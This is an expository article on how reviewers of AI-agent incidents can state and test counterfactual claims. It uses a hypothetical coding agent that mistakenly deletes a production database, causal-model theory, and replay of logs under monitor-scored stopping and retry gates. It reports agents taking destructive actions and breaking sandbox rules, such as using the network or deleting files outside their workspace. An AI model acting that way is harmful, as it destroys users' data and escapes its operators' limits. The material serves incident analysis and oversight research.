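# Unidentifiable Counterfactuals in Post-Incident Reviews of Autonomous AI Agents

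## What a review asks after an AI agent causes harm

A post-incident review is an inquiry into why a harmful event happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Aviation, healthcare and industry have formal reporting systems that feed such reviews, and organisations that build and run AI agents are starting to need them too. Reviewers of agent incidents eventually write that the harm would not have occurred under some other model, prompt, permission or approval rule. This is a counterfactual, a claim about how events would have gone under conditions that did not hold. Reviewers can check some counterfactuals against records or experiments, but statisticians call others unidentifiable because their answers depend on an assumption about chance that no amount of data can test.

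### Agents, policies and logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that carry out tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. Many consist of a language model inside ordinary software, which passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a terminal and feeds the results back. The paper defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. In one of its cases, an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

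An agent's policy is everything that determines how it acts in a given situation: its model, prompt, permissions and approval rules. Two deployments of the same model therefore run different policies if only one has permission to delete files. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and results in one run of an agent, and the log is the recorded part of that trajectory. Logs often leave out details a reviewer would want. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, but they note that some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default.

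### What reviews are for

The operator of an agent mostly wants to prevent a recurrence, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls prevention the main goal of incident analysis. Regulators and the public want an account of what happened. Ezell and colleagues doubt that they will get one from developers' internal reviews, since developers have little incentive to share what they find. An injured party wants to know who is liable. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Pearl (2019) writes that civil courts hold a defendant responsible if it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

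Regulators already require causal findings on short deadlines. The EU's AI Act gives providers two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI added a commitment to root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues pointed out at the time that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to use. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting frameworks and found that they differed substantially on causality. In the European Commission's template, reporters answer "What is the likely cause?" and leave definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD has reporters separate direct causes from contributing factors and pick from categories such as human error or intentional misuse. A reporter could complete those fields without considering what would have happened if the cause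 had been absent.

Ezell and colleagues go further than either body on evidence. They sort possible causes into system factors such as a badly written prompt, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as overlooking a warning. They then match these causes with the records an investigator would need, and present this classification as a source of hypotheses. They expect investigators will sometimes have to re-simulate an incident, but they offer no rule for what a re-simulation establishes.

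Research on agent failures has a similar gap. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a common method is to collect finished trajectories, have a person or a language model read them, and label each with a failure type from a list. The HORIZON project labelled more than 3,100 trajectories this way without restarting any agent partway through a run. Another project, MAST, derived 14 failure types from 150 trajectories, but according to its own report, verification failures often occur in successful runs too. Such a fault may still have been decisive in a particular failure, but the label alone cannot show whether it was.

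### A deleted database

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent to clear old records out of a test database. The agent has passwords for both the test database and the production database, which serves the company's customers, and its approval rules let it run any command without asking. It connects to the production database by mistake and deletes it.

A reviewer then names an alternative policy that would supposedly have prevented the harm. It keeps the same model, prompt and passwords but adds one rule requiring the agent to ask an engineer for confirmation before deleting anything.

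The company also has a saved state from shortly before the deletion, a copy of the environment and the agent's context from which the run can continue. Continuations differ because language models usually generate text partly at random and server response times vary. The reviewers therefore restart the agent many thousands of times in an isolated copy, enough to make sampling error negligible. The agent deletes the production database in 30% of runs under the actual policy. It still does so in 20% of runs under the confirmation policy, because the engineer on duty sometimes approves a request without reading it properly.

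The confirmation rule reduces deletions by ten in every hundred runs. But the customers lost their data in one particular run, and we cannot tell from the two percentages whether the rule would have saved the database in that run.

### Seeing, intervening and looking back

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. In the database case, seeing would mean going through old logs and comparing the runs in which an agent asked for confirmation with those in which it did not. This comparison can mislead badly, because if agents ask mostly when a task already looks dangerous, asking will be associated with harm. Doing means imposing the confirmation rule and counting the outcomes, as the reviewers did with their reruns. Imagining means taking a run that is known to have ended in a deletion under the actual policy and asking how that same run would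 have ended under the other one.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, showed that even a very simple agent can behave very differently when researchers intervene on its environment than when they only observe it. They trained two agents to collect a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. In the first agent's training mazes, the type of floor always matched the side the pill was on; the second agent trained on every combination. In mazes where floor and pill matched, both went to the correct side at least 98% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill without regard to the floor. With the pill on the left, the second agent still went left in 99.6% of runs, but the first did so in only 54%, which is about chance. The first agent had learned to follow the floor, which a log of its successes would not have revealed.

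Writing down a counterfactual question requires a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as having four parts: a set of observed variables; a set of background variables, or noise terms, that the model does not explain; for each observed variable, a function that computes it from its causes and noise terms; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so fixing their values determines every observed variable.

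Déletang and colleagues describe an agent in this form. The agent's action at step *t* is *a*ₜ = *A*(*m*ₜ, ω), where *m*ₜ is its memory and ω a random seed, and similar functions produce the memory, the state of the world and what the agent observes. For the database case a much coarser model will do:

harm = *f*(policy, *U*)

Here *U* is the noise, standing for everything that varied between one rerun and the next.

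Given a model, reviewers compute a counterfactual in three steps. They infer the noise from what happened (abduction), change the policy in the model (action), and predict the outcome using the inferred noise (prediction). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses these customary names.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three levels using an imaginary group of patients, a quarter of whom have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and none of the others. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this model. An observer therefore sees 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, and the drug looks effective. Intervening gives the opposite result, since only 25%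 of patients survive if everyone is treated, compared with 40% if no one is.

Three steps give the probability that the drug would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. The first, inference, finds how many of the patients who went untreated and died were resistant. Very few resistant patients end up in that group, and they make up only 2.2% of it. The second step gives the patient the drug. The third predicts that resistant patients survive and everyone else dies, so the probability is 2.2%. Using the 25% from the experiment instead would overstate it by a factor of more than ten.

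The answer in the example can be calculated because the functions and the noise are given. Reviewers of a real incident have only reruns and a log, so they must get the functions and the noise from another source.

### One coin, two answers

The simplest example of the problem has two policies, each of which causes harm half the time, and a single fair coin flip as the noise. Suppose heads leads to harm under both policies and tails leads to harm under neither. If a run ended in harm, the coin must have landed heads, so the alternative policy would also have caused harm on that flip.

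Suppose instead that heads leads to harm only under the actual policy, and tails only under the alternative. The harmful run again came up heads, but this time switching to the alternative would have prevented the harm, as it would in every harmful run under the actual policy. Rerunning both policies a million times would show harm in about half the runs of each, in both this case and the previous one.

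The case closely resembles one that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes from Pearl, about a bet on a fair coin. In one model the player wins by guessing the toss correctly, and in the other the player wins on heads regardless of the guess. Either guess wins half the time in both models, but for a given toss, changing the guess always changes the result in the first model and never does in the second.

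Each run is one of four types, depending on what would happen in it under each policy. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) uses the same four types for any cause and effect that each take two values. The table gives each type's share under the two arrangements of the coin, and under a third in which each policy has its own coin.

| Type of run | Same direction | Opposite directions | Separate coins |
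|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under both policies | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Harm under the actual policy only | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Harm under the alternative only | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Harm under neither | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Harm rate, actual policy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm rate, alternative policy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of harmful runs the alternative would have prevented | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Reruns measure the two harm rates. Those rates, and the fact that the four shares add up to 100%, give three equations for four unknowns, so one share remains undetermined. Knowing that the run in question ended in harm rules out the two types without harm under the actual policy. But it doesn't help divide the weight between the remaining two, and the answer depends entirely on that division.

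*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) defines a quantity as identifiable from a given kind of data, under stated assumptions, if every model that satisfies the assumptions and yields those data gives the quantity the same value. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that give it different values. The two arrangements of the coin are such a pair. More reruns would estimate the 50% more precisely but would not resolve the disagreement between the two models.

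The same problem arises when outcomes are numerical rather than yes-or-no. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) builds two models of a drug trial whose results match at every dose. In the first, a patient who does better than average at one dose would also do better than average at another. In the second, the patients' ranking reverses between a dose of 4 and a dose of 6. For a patient who scored 5 on the health measure at a dose of 4, De Lara's formulas give a score at a dose of 6 of about 6.9 in the first model and 12.6 in the second.

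Some counterfactuals pass the test. Shpitser and Pearl give a procedure for working out which retrospective questions experiments can answer, so Pearl's claim that experiments alone can answer none is too sweeping. In the database case, an easy example is an alternative policy that withheld the production password. If that left the agent with no way to delete the database, then under every model the deletion would not have happened.

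An obvious remedy is to rerun with the other policy while holding the coin fixed. Déletang and colleagues can do this in their simulator because the program stores its random seed and they control everything the seed affects. In a deployed agent, the coin stands for many things, some of which nobody recorded, and it is often unclear what "the same chance" would mean once the agent has taken a different action.

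Because of such difficulties, De Lara recounts, the statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and advised confining causal analysis to the effects of interventions. De Lara answers that people need these counterfactuals to define notions such as harm and fairness to an individual, so analysts should state openly which untestable assumption an answer rests on. An operator deciding whether to adopt the confirmation rule can follow Dawid's advice, because that decision requires only the fall from 30% to 20%. A court applying the but-for test cannot, because it must know whether confirmation would more likely than not have saved this database, and the reruns alone are consistent with any probability from one third to one.

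## Stating the claim so that evidence can bear on it

Suppose the reviewer of the database deletion writes, "A confirmation rule would have prevented the deletion." The operator will probably read this as a forecast that the rule will make deletions rarer, while the customers' lawyers will read it as a finding about the run that lost the customers' data. These readings need different evidence, and the reviewer can separate them by specifying five things: the alternative policy, when it takes effect, what else stays the same, the outcome, and how chance is treated.

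### The five parts of a claim

The alternative policy needs enough detail for someone to run it. "More human oversight" is too vague. "Confirmation before deleting anything" is more specific, but the reviewer still has to say which commands count as deletions, what the engineer sees in the request, and what happens if nobody answers. A request that names the production database in plain words would probably get fewer careless approvals than one showing only the raw command, so the 20% harm rate applies only to the version the reviewers ran.

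The rule's timing matters because the reruns switch it on at the saved state, shortly before the deletion. If the rule had applied from the start of the task, the agent would also have had to ask the engineer before every legitimate deletion in the test database. By the time the dangerous request arrived, the engineer might have been approving requests out of habit.

The reviewer then lists what stays the same, which here includes the engineer's instructions, the passwords, the contents of both databases and the person on duty. Rate claims need this list too, since they refer to situations like this one. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter in computer scientist Chris Johnson's handbook on incident reporting, shows why with an imaginary record of ship fires. Ten began at an exposed exhaust manifold and six at another hot engine part, so the manifold looks like the likelier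 source of a new fire. But if nine of the ten manifold fires involved a different kind of fuel leak from the new fire, they provide little evidence about its source. A saved state specifies which situations count as similar far more precisely than a company's old logs can.

The outcome should be defined so that two people would score it the same way. "The agent deletes the production database" meets this standard, but it excludes an agent that overwrites every table and includes a deletion that a backup reverses in five minutes. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing moderation policies on simulated online communities. It warns that the conclusion about an intervention depends on the threshold that defines the outcome, such as how toxic a thread must become to count as harassment, and recommends reporting results at several thresholds. A reviewer of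 a database incident could likewise report one result for all deletions and another for only those that no backup could reverse.

Chance is the part that reviewers most easily overlook. Each rerun makes new random draws, so a reviewer can't treat the share of reruns that leave the database intact as the probability that a policy would have prevented the deletion. That share is 80% under the confirmation rule, but it is 70% under the actual policy, so the same reasoning would imply that changing nothing would probably have prevented the deletion. Most of the 80% reflects the better luck that the agent usually has from that state. To ask whether the rule would have prevented the deletion in the original run, the reviewer has to keep the random draws the same as in that run.

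### One sentence, three claims

Once the five parts are fixed, the reviewer's sentence can be read as any of three claims, all about the same rule, switched on at the saved state.

| Claim | Rewritten sentence | Chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | From this saved state, the rule lowers the share of runs in which the agent deletes the production database from 30% to 20%. | Drawn afresh in every run | Reruns under both policies |
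| Run-specific claim | In the run that ended in the deletion, the production database would have survived under the rule. | Held as it fell | The log, reruns and usually an assumption about noise |
| Single-step claim | When the agent issued the logged delete command, the rule would have paused it and sent the engineer a request. | Plays no part if the rule is fixed | The log and the text of the rule |

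The rate claim compares two probabilities, *p*₁ = 0.30 for harm under the actual policy and *p*₀ = 0.20 for harm under the alternative. More reruns give more precise estimates of both.

The run-specific claim becomes a quantity called the probability of necessity:

PN = P(no harm under the alternative policy | harm under the actual policy)

The condition after the bar restricts the question to runs that ended in harm under the actual policy. As with the coin, reruns alone do not determine this number.

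The single-step claim covers only what would have changed at that step, not the final outcome. To test it, a reviewer finds the delete command in the log and checks that the rule covers it. If the alternative were a different model instead of a fixed rule, the reviewer would have to give that model the logged context repeatedly and count how often it issued the same command. Reviewers can switch from this claim to the run-specific one without noticing, because "the rule would have stopped the command" sounds like "the rule would have saved the database". But the rule only pauses the command, and the engineer may still approve it.

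A run-specific claim can also be true when the corresponding rate claim is false. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) gives the example of a train driver who arrives at work ten minutes late, so the train leaves late and hits a bus at a level crossing. If the driver had been punctual, the train would have missed the bus, but punctual trains are no less likely to hit buses in general. Similarly, starting the coding agent a minute later might have led to different text and a harmless run, but recommending later starts would be useless because they would not make harmful runs less likely in general.

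### Necessity and sufficiency

A cause is necessary for a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. It is sufficient if introducing it reliably produces the harm. Goyal and colleagues turn the second idea into a probability as well. In terms of the two policies, it is

PS = P(harm under the actual policy | no harm under the alternative policy)

This probability of sufficiency starts from runs that went well with the safeguard and asks how many would have gone badly without it.

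Their worked example has 1,000 simulated discussion threads, run with and without a bot that answers the first uncivil message. Without the bot 30% of threads escalate to severe harassment, and with it 8% do. If the bot never provokes an escalation that would not otherwise have happened, the two probabilities follow from the rates:

PN = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 ≈ 0.73

PS = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 ≈ 0.24

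The bot would have averted 73% of the escalations that happened without it, but only 24% of the threads that stayed civil with the bot would have escalated without it. These figures assume that the bot makes no thread worse, though Goyal and colleagues admit that a patronising bot might do so. Under the same assumption about the confirmation rule, its probability of necessity is one third and its probability of sufficiency is one eighth.

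The labels depend on what the reviewer treats as the cause, which here is the missing safeguard. Suppose a reviewer asks whether adding the rule would be sufficient to save a database that was otherwise going to be deleted. The answer is the first number, even though the question uses the word "sufficient". Writing out the probability is safer than relying on either label.

Goyal and colleagues use the probability of necessity for case review and liability, and the probability of sufficiency for choosing policies. They are right about necessity, but an operator can choose a policy without knowing the probability of sufficiency. That probability is also counterfactual, since it concerns what would have happened in runs that ended well, and it depends on the same untestable assumption. To decide whether to adopt the confirmation rule, the operator needs to know the two harm rates, roughly how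 often such situations arise, and how much the interruptions would disrupt engineers' work.

Liability requires the run-specific probability, and some courts try to estimate it from rates with a rule of thumb. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites a 2004 case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the plaintiff's risk. If nothing else distorts the comparison, a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least 50%.

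In the database case, leaving out the rule multiplies the risk by only 1.5, so a claimant would fail the doubling test. Failing it doesn't show that the rule probably wouldn't have helped. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the probability of necessity can exceed 50% even when the risk has less than doubled, unless the safer option never causes harm that the riskier one would have avoided.

### Counterfactual tests in accident investigation

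Accident investigators used counterfactual tests long before AI agents existed. *Causal Analysis* (Johnson, 2003) describes the US Department of Energy's procedure. Investigators chart the events, start with the one just before the incident and ask whether the incident would have occurred without it. If so, they treat the event as background and move back to the one before. If not, they ask what led to the event, why the safeguards failed and whether the event is part of a wider pattern. The procedure fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the incident alone, because investigators would then treat both as background.

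Johnson applies the test to NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Ground software had calculated thruster data in imperial units, while the navigators expected metric ones. In the week before the spacecraft reached Mars in September 1999, the team discussed a fifth course correction but did not carry it out, and NASA lost the orbiter. Johnson concludes that the correction would probably have saved it, though another investigator could reasonably treat the missed correction as background. Johnson's answer depends on the team performing the correction properly and in time, and on there being no other navigation fault. These conditions are part of the claim, but simply asking whether the correction would have saved the orbiter leaves them unstated. Reviewers of an agent can often restart it to check such conditions, which was impossible with the orbiter.

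The tests also differ in how much certainty they require, and they give different results for the missing confirmation rule. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* has the strictest wording. The analyst supposes that a factor had been absent while "everything else" stayed "the same", and asks whether the event would still have happened. An answer of "yes" or "could have" rules out the factor. The test works well for the death of a pilot in Warsaw in 1993, when an airliner overran the runway and hit an earth bank. The collision passes because it is very hard to imagine the same fatal blow without it. The missing confirmation rule fails because the agent could still have deleted the database with the rule in place.

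The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor less strictly, as one without which the occurrence would "probably" not have happened, where "probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%. Under the bureau's earlier, stricter test, its reports tended to list technical faults and pilots' actions but leave out organisational causes. Whether the missing rule meets the current definition is undecided, because the reruns alone are consistent with likelihoods both above and below 66%. The ATSB's category "other factor that increased risk" includes factors like this, whose contribution the evidence cannot settle.

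International aviation rules set the least demanding standard. They define a contributing factor as one whose absence "would have reduced the probability" of the accident, according to *Removal of causes in final reports*, a paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA). This is a rate claim, and the fall from 30% to 20% meets the definition.

After a fatal crash at Lockhart River in 2005, Australia's aviation regulator told the inquest that the 66% threshold was too low. The coroner doubted that investigators could measure the accuracy of their reasoning so precisely, especially where human behaviour was involved. That objection has less force against an agent's harm rates, which reviewers can measure by running the agent thousands of times. But it still holds for claims about a particular run, because these rest on an assumption about noise, and reviewers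 can't learn how much to trust that assumption by running the agent more times.

### The objection from hindsight

Many people who work in safety distrust all "if only they had" sentences. The software architect Nygard describes a review of software builds that failed because a storage volume was full. One participant says the administrators did not set up automatic file deletion, and another says the developers did not clean up after old builds. Nygard objects that these, unlike the full volume, are things that did not happen and so cannot have caused anything. Reviewers could also list such omissions endlessly, and a team blamed for one has reason to defend itself by pointing to another team's.

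Hindsight makes the problem worse. IFALPA argues that it is very easy to look back at a crew's decisions and call them causes, and that the word "cause" always implies blame. Dekker (2017) contrasts investigations that treat human error as the cause of a mishap with those that treat it as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. In the database case, "if only the engineer had withheld the production password" sounds damning now, but the engineer may have had no reason at the time to expect the agent to use it.

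Nygard's claim that absences cannot be causes is the weakest part of the objection. Philosophers have long used counterfactual conditionals to explain causation, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that decades of debate have cast doubt on the simple versions. The explanation Nygard accepts, that the builds failed because the volume was full, suggests that they would have succeeded if it had not been. The worries about blame and the endless supply of alternatives are much harder to dismiss.

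Nygard suggests rewriting each such sentence as a prediction, as in "If we configure file purging, then this won't happen again." Reviewers can test a recommendation of this kind, though "won't happen again" is usually too strong. It would be false of the confirmation rule, since deletions still occur in 20% of runs with the rule in place. Reviewers could instead predict that the rule will cut deletions from 30% to 20% of runs in situations like the saved state. They can check that without imagining a different past or accusing anyone. The ATSB similarly ranks safety factors by the risk they pose to future operations, not by whether they contributed to a particular accident.

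The reply works for prevention, but a review that must settle liability cannot avoid looking back.

### Where claims go wrong

Some reviews claim that an alternative would have prevented the incident but don't specify the alternative. Johnson asks how anyone could establish objectively that "improved training" would have saved the Climate Orbiter, and "a safer model would not have done this" has the same flaw. If "safer" means only that the model would not have deleted the database, the claim is true by definition. Reviewers could test the claim if it named a model and stated the prompt.

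Other reviews choose the alternative to fit the outcome. A rule against deleting any database with this one's exact name would reduce the harm rate from this saved state to zero but would not protect databases with other names. Johnson calls the search for such minimal fixes a hunt for "silver bullets", which overlooks other combinations of causes that could produce a similar failure. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down the alternative and the outcome they will measure before the reruns, then testing the same policy from saved states in other tasks. If they try fifty prompts with twenty runs each and report only the best, its apparent advantage will be partly luck.

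The same caution applies to standards. NASA tightened its oversight of contractors partly because it lost the Climate Orbiter and its sister craft, the Mars Polar Lander. Johnson therefore compares the lander's reviews only with guidance that existed while engineers were building the spacecraft.

A third mistake is to assume someone had an option they didn't have. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield) describes an automated system in which a human can prevent a bad outcome by aborting, but only if an alarm appears early enough for them to respond. In the incident it describes, the alarm appears too late. If an analyst sets "human aborts" to true in the causal model, the bad outcome disappears, and the analyst might conclude that the human could have prevented it. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that conclusion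 only if the person had a sequence of steps available and the authority, information and resources to carry them out. Otherwise, they look at what left so little time to respond.

A confirmation rule would not have been an available alternative if each request expired before the engineer could read it. Availability at the time matters less when the purpose is prevention. An operator deciding what to run next can sensibly consider a model released a month after the deletion, but that model's results cannot support a finding that the company should have used it on the day.

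## Checking what the log settles by itself

A reviewer who has stated a claim precisely can test it against the existing log before paying for any reruns. If the alternative policy differs from the actual one only by a rule written in code, the reviewer can apply that rule to the recorded inputs and find the step at which events would have departed from the record. Everything before that step would have happened as recorded. Depending on the rule, the log may also show what would have happened afterward.

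Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out when a log is enough to answer a counterfactual question. They designed their method for approving changes in advance, when a company wants to tighten a safety rule or install a new model and needs to know how much of the resulting risk it can determine from its old logs. Much of the method also works on a single run that has already gone wrong.

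### Replaying a run up to the first deviation

The agents in the paper propose tool calls, such as shell commands. A second model, the monitor, scores the risk of each call from 0 to 1, and a gate lets the call through if the score is below a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, a stopping gate ends the run, while a retry gate refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. The logs come from agents whose gate let every call through.

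To replay a run, the reviewer takes the recorded input at each step, works out what the alternative rule would have done with it, and compares this with what the actual rule did. No command executes during the replay. The first deviation is the first step where the two rules differ. If they never differ, the run agrees with the alternative rule and would have ended the same way under it. If they do differ, the case is a stop when the alternative rule ends the run at the first deviation, and a continuation when the agent would have carried on from there.

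In the paper's toy example, steps 0 to 3 have monitor scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would end the run at step 2. This would have prevented harm at step 3 but not at step 1, so a log that records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run doesn't show whether the gate would have prevented it. With a retry gate, the agent would have read a refusal at step 2 and tried again, but the log contains no such attempt.

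The answer for the stopping gate applies to this particular run and needs no assumption about noise. Until step 2, the agent receives the same inputs and the same chance events occur under both policies. The alternative policy ends the run at step 2, so later chance events can't affect the outcome. Every structural causal model that fits these facts therefore gives the same answer, as with the withheld production password. After a refusal, the run continues, and the agent's next command depends on chance events that nobody observed.

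In the database case, suppose the alternative were a rule that ended the run at any command deleting production data. The reviewer could establish from the logged command and the text of the rule that the agent would not have deleted the database in that run. The confirmation rule also intervenes at that command, but it sends the engineer a request, and the log contains neither the request nor an answer. Replay can also refute the claim that the confirmation rule would have prevented the deletion. If the agent had deleted the data through a maintenance script that the rule did not cover, it would have taken the same steps with the rule in place.

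### Adding up the three cases

For a log of many runs, Zhao and colleagues add the cases together. For a yes-or-no harm, their formula becomes

P′(harm) = P(harm and agree) + E[*b* × 1(stop)] + P′(harm and continue)

Here P′ is a probability under the alternative policy, and P and E are a probability and an average over runs under the actual policy. The factor 1(stop) is 1 for runs the alternative rule would have stopped and 0 for the rest, and *b* is the probability of harm the analyst assigns to a stopped run. The analyst can read the first term directly from an adequate log and calculate the second from it. The third concerns continuations that may never have taken place.

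The analyst must be able to compute both rules from recorded inputs. The formula also rests on three assumptions that the log cannot confirm.

The first assumption is that nothing else changes. The model, tools, users and random sampling must all behave as they did in the logged runs. A supplier breaks this assumption if it updates the model without announcing the update or changing the model's name.

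The agent must also not anticipate the change. Zhao and colleagues ran 400 tasks with a stopping gate the agent didn't know about, and again with the same gate announced in the prompt. The gate stopped 153 runs when unannounced and 181 when announced. So if a reviewer's alternative policy mentions the confirmation rule in the prompt, the reviewer can't replay the log up to the delete command, because the agent would have read a different prompt from the start. People can anticipate a rule too. An engineer who knew the agent had to ask before deleting might have been less careful with the production password.

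Finally, the analyst has to state how to score a stopped run, because a log made with a permissive gate contains no stops. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped run as a failed task, keep any harm done before the stop and add none afterwards. In one log of 1,000 runs, this gave a harm rate of 3.9% under a stopping gate. But the gate would have stopped 372 of those runs before any harm, and an engineer might then have restarted the task or finished it by hand. If a share *p* of these runs still led to harm, the rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × *p*, which passes 10% once *p* exceeds about 16%. Similarly, in a review, the claim "The agent would not have deleted the database in that run" can be true even if a colleague would have restarted the agent ten minutes later with the same result.

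### From approving changes to reviewing incidents

When a company approves a change in advance and assumes that nothing else will change, it is predicting months of future use. In a review, the reviewer has already listed what stays the same, so the assumption is part of the claim. This makes it easier to defend, but the reviewer still has to ask whether people or the agent would have acted differently if they had known about the rule.

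Replay also gives a separate result for each run, so it can identify the harmful runs in which a gate would have prevented the harm. This matters more to a reviewer than to someone approving a change. In one experiment, an agent handled airline bookings, and harm meant changing a booking in violation of the airline's policy. Harm occurred in 51.2% of 1,200 runs when every call was allowed. When those runs were replayed with a stopping gate, the rate was 46.25%. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a stop never adds harm, so these figures imply that the gate would have prevented the harm in about one in ten of the harmful runs. That fraction is the gate's probability of necessity, a quantity that reruns alone could not determine for the confirmation rule.

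When the researchers ran the stopping gate live, 554 of 1,200 runs ended in harm, compared with 555 in the replay. This supports using the method to estimate rates, but it doesn't show that the verdicts on individual runs are correct, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

The paper's ranges for harm rates carry over less well, because they describe rates, not any particular run. A file of past incidents contains only runs that ended badly. Reviewers can use it to find which of those harms a stopping rule would have prevented, but they also need the harmless runs to estimate a harm rate or measure how much useful work the rule would have cut short.

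### What the log has to contain

In the toy example, the missing time of harm makes the stopping gate's effect impossible to determine. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general test. Each run contributes to the first two terms of the formula: its recorded loss if it agrees, its declared loss if the alternative rule stops it, and zero if it continues. A log determines the sum of these terms, whatever mixture of runs produced it, if and only if all runs that leave the same record make the same contribution.

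The proof that this condition is necessary uses the same reasoning as the example with two arrangements of the coin. Suppose two runs leave identical records but contribute differently, like the toy run with harm at step 1 and the one with harm at step 3. If every run is of the early kind, the gate prevents no harm, and if every run is of the late kind, it prevents all of it. The log is the same in both cases, so it is compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 1, however many runs it contains.

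The researchers took 300 runs of a coding agent and calculated the highest harm rate, with a stopping gate in place, that the data could not exclude at 95% confidence. This ceiling was 6.4% when the log recorded harm at each step and 15.9% when they removed that field. In a second log of 1,000 runs, removing the field raised the ceiling from 5.1% to 11.1%.

A reviewer doesn't need a field to have been logged if they can reconstruct it. In the airline experiment, the agent's calls fully determined the state of the booking database, so the researchers ran their harm checker on the logged calls and recovered the time of harm in all 1,200 runs. They also recomputed all 3,589 monitor scores in another log by running the monitor again. Some other harms can't be timed from the log. If a company knows that customer records leaked during a run but can't work out when, it can't tell whether a gate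 that stopped the run halfway would have prevented the leak.

Reviewers can tell from a log what a stricter stopping rule than the one in force would have cut off, but not what a looser one would have let through. Zhao and colleagues imagine replacing a gate that blocks every proposal with one that runs every proposal. The new gate causes damage whenever the system is in an outdated state, which the log does not record. That could be 10% of runs or 90%, and the old gate's logs would look the same either way. Most reviews propose a stricter rule, whose effects are easier to determine from the log.

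### When the run would have continued

An analyst can sometimes work out the harm rate from the log alone, even for a new rule that lets the agent carry on. This requires a condition called support, which means that every input the new rule would lead to for an unchanged part of the system, such as the agent, a tool or the engineer, must have some chance of occurring at the same point under the actual policy. The log must also record those inputs, everything the new rule depends on and everything needed to score the outcome. The analyst can then calculate the harm rate by combining the observed frequencies step by step with the g-formula, which James Robins published in 1986.

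In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a fair coin chooses between two actions, one of which leads to harm in a quarter of runs and the other in three quarters. The alternative policy always takes the action the coin did not choose, and its harm rate is still 50%. The log contains enough runs with each action to settle this claim about the rate, but only this claim.

The logs of a company that never used the confirmation rule contain no confirmation requests, so the rule has no support in them. A reviewer cannot calculate the engineer's answers from code either. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the same obstacle in Microsoft's system for placing adverts beside search results. The researchers knew the functions their own software computed but not how users would respond.

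To measure how much a lack of support matters, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 runs of a coding agent in a sandbox, with every call allowed. They counted a run as harmful if the agent executed a command that broke the sandbox's rules, for instance by using the network or deleting files outside its workspace. They considered two retry gates, each allowing two more attempts after a refusal. The lenient gate would have blocked at least one call in 14% of the runs, and the strict gate in 41%. The researchers decided in advance to approve a gate if they could show, at 95% confidence, that at most 25% of runs would be harmful and at least 37% would complete the task.

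The strict gate agreed with 4,271 of the logged runs, 387 of which were harmful. It would have blocked the other 2,929. In 92 of these, the block would have come at the last step, when the agent had no further move, and 23 of those 92 had already caused harm. In the remaining 2,837 runs, the agent would have continued. If all of them ended in harm, the harm rate would be (387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200, or 45.1%. If harm occurred only in agreeing runs or before a block, the rate would be 10.0%. The log is consistent with both an agent that gives up after any refusal, which would produce the lower figure, and one that breaks the rules whenever it gets another chance, which would produce the higher.

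The researchers had also saved the state of the sandbox before every high-scoring step, so they could rerun only the continuations that the log did not determine. For the strict gate, 730 of these continuations ended in harm. Together with the 387 and the 23, this gave a harm rate of 15.8%. The researchers finalized their predictions before looking at the results of live runs with both gates.

| Harm rate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
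|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Log, with each refusal treated as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log, ignoring the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |

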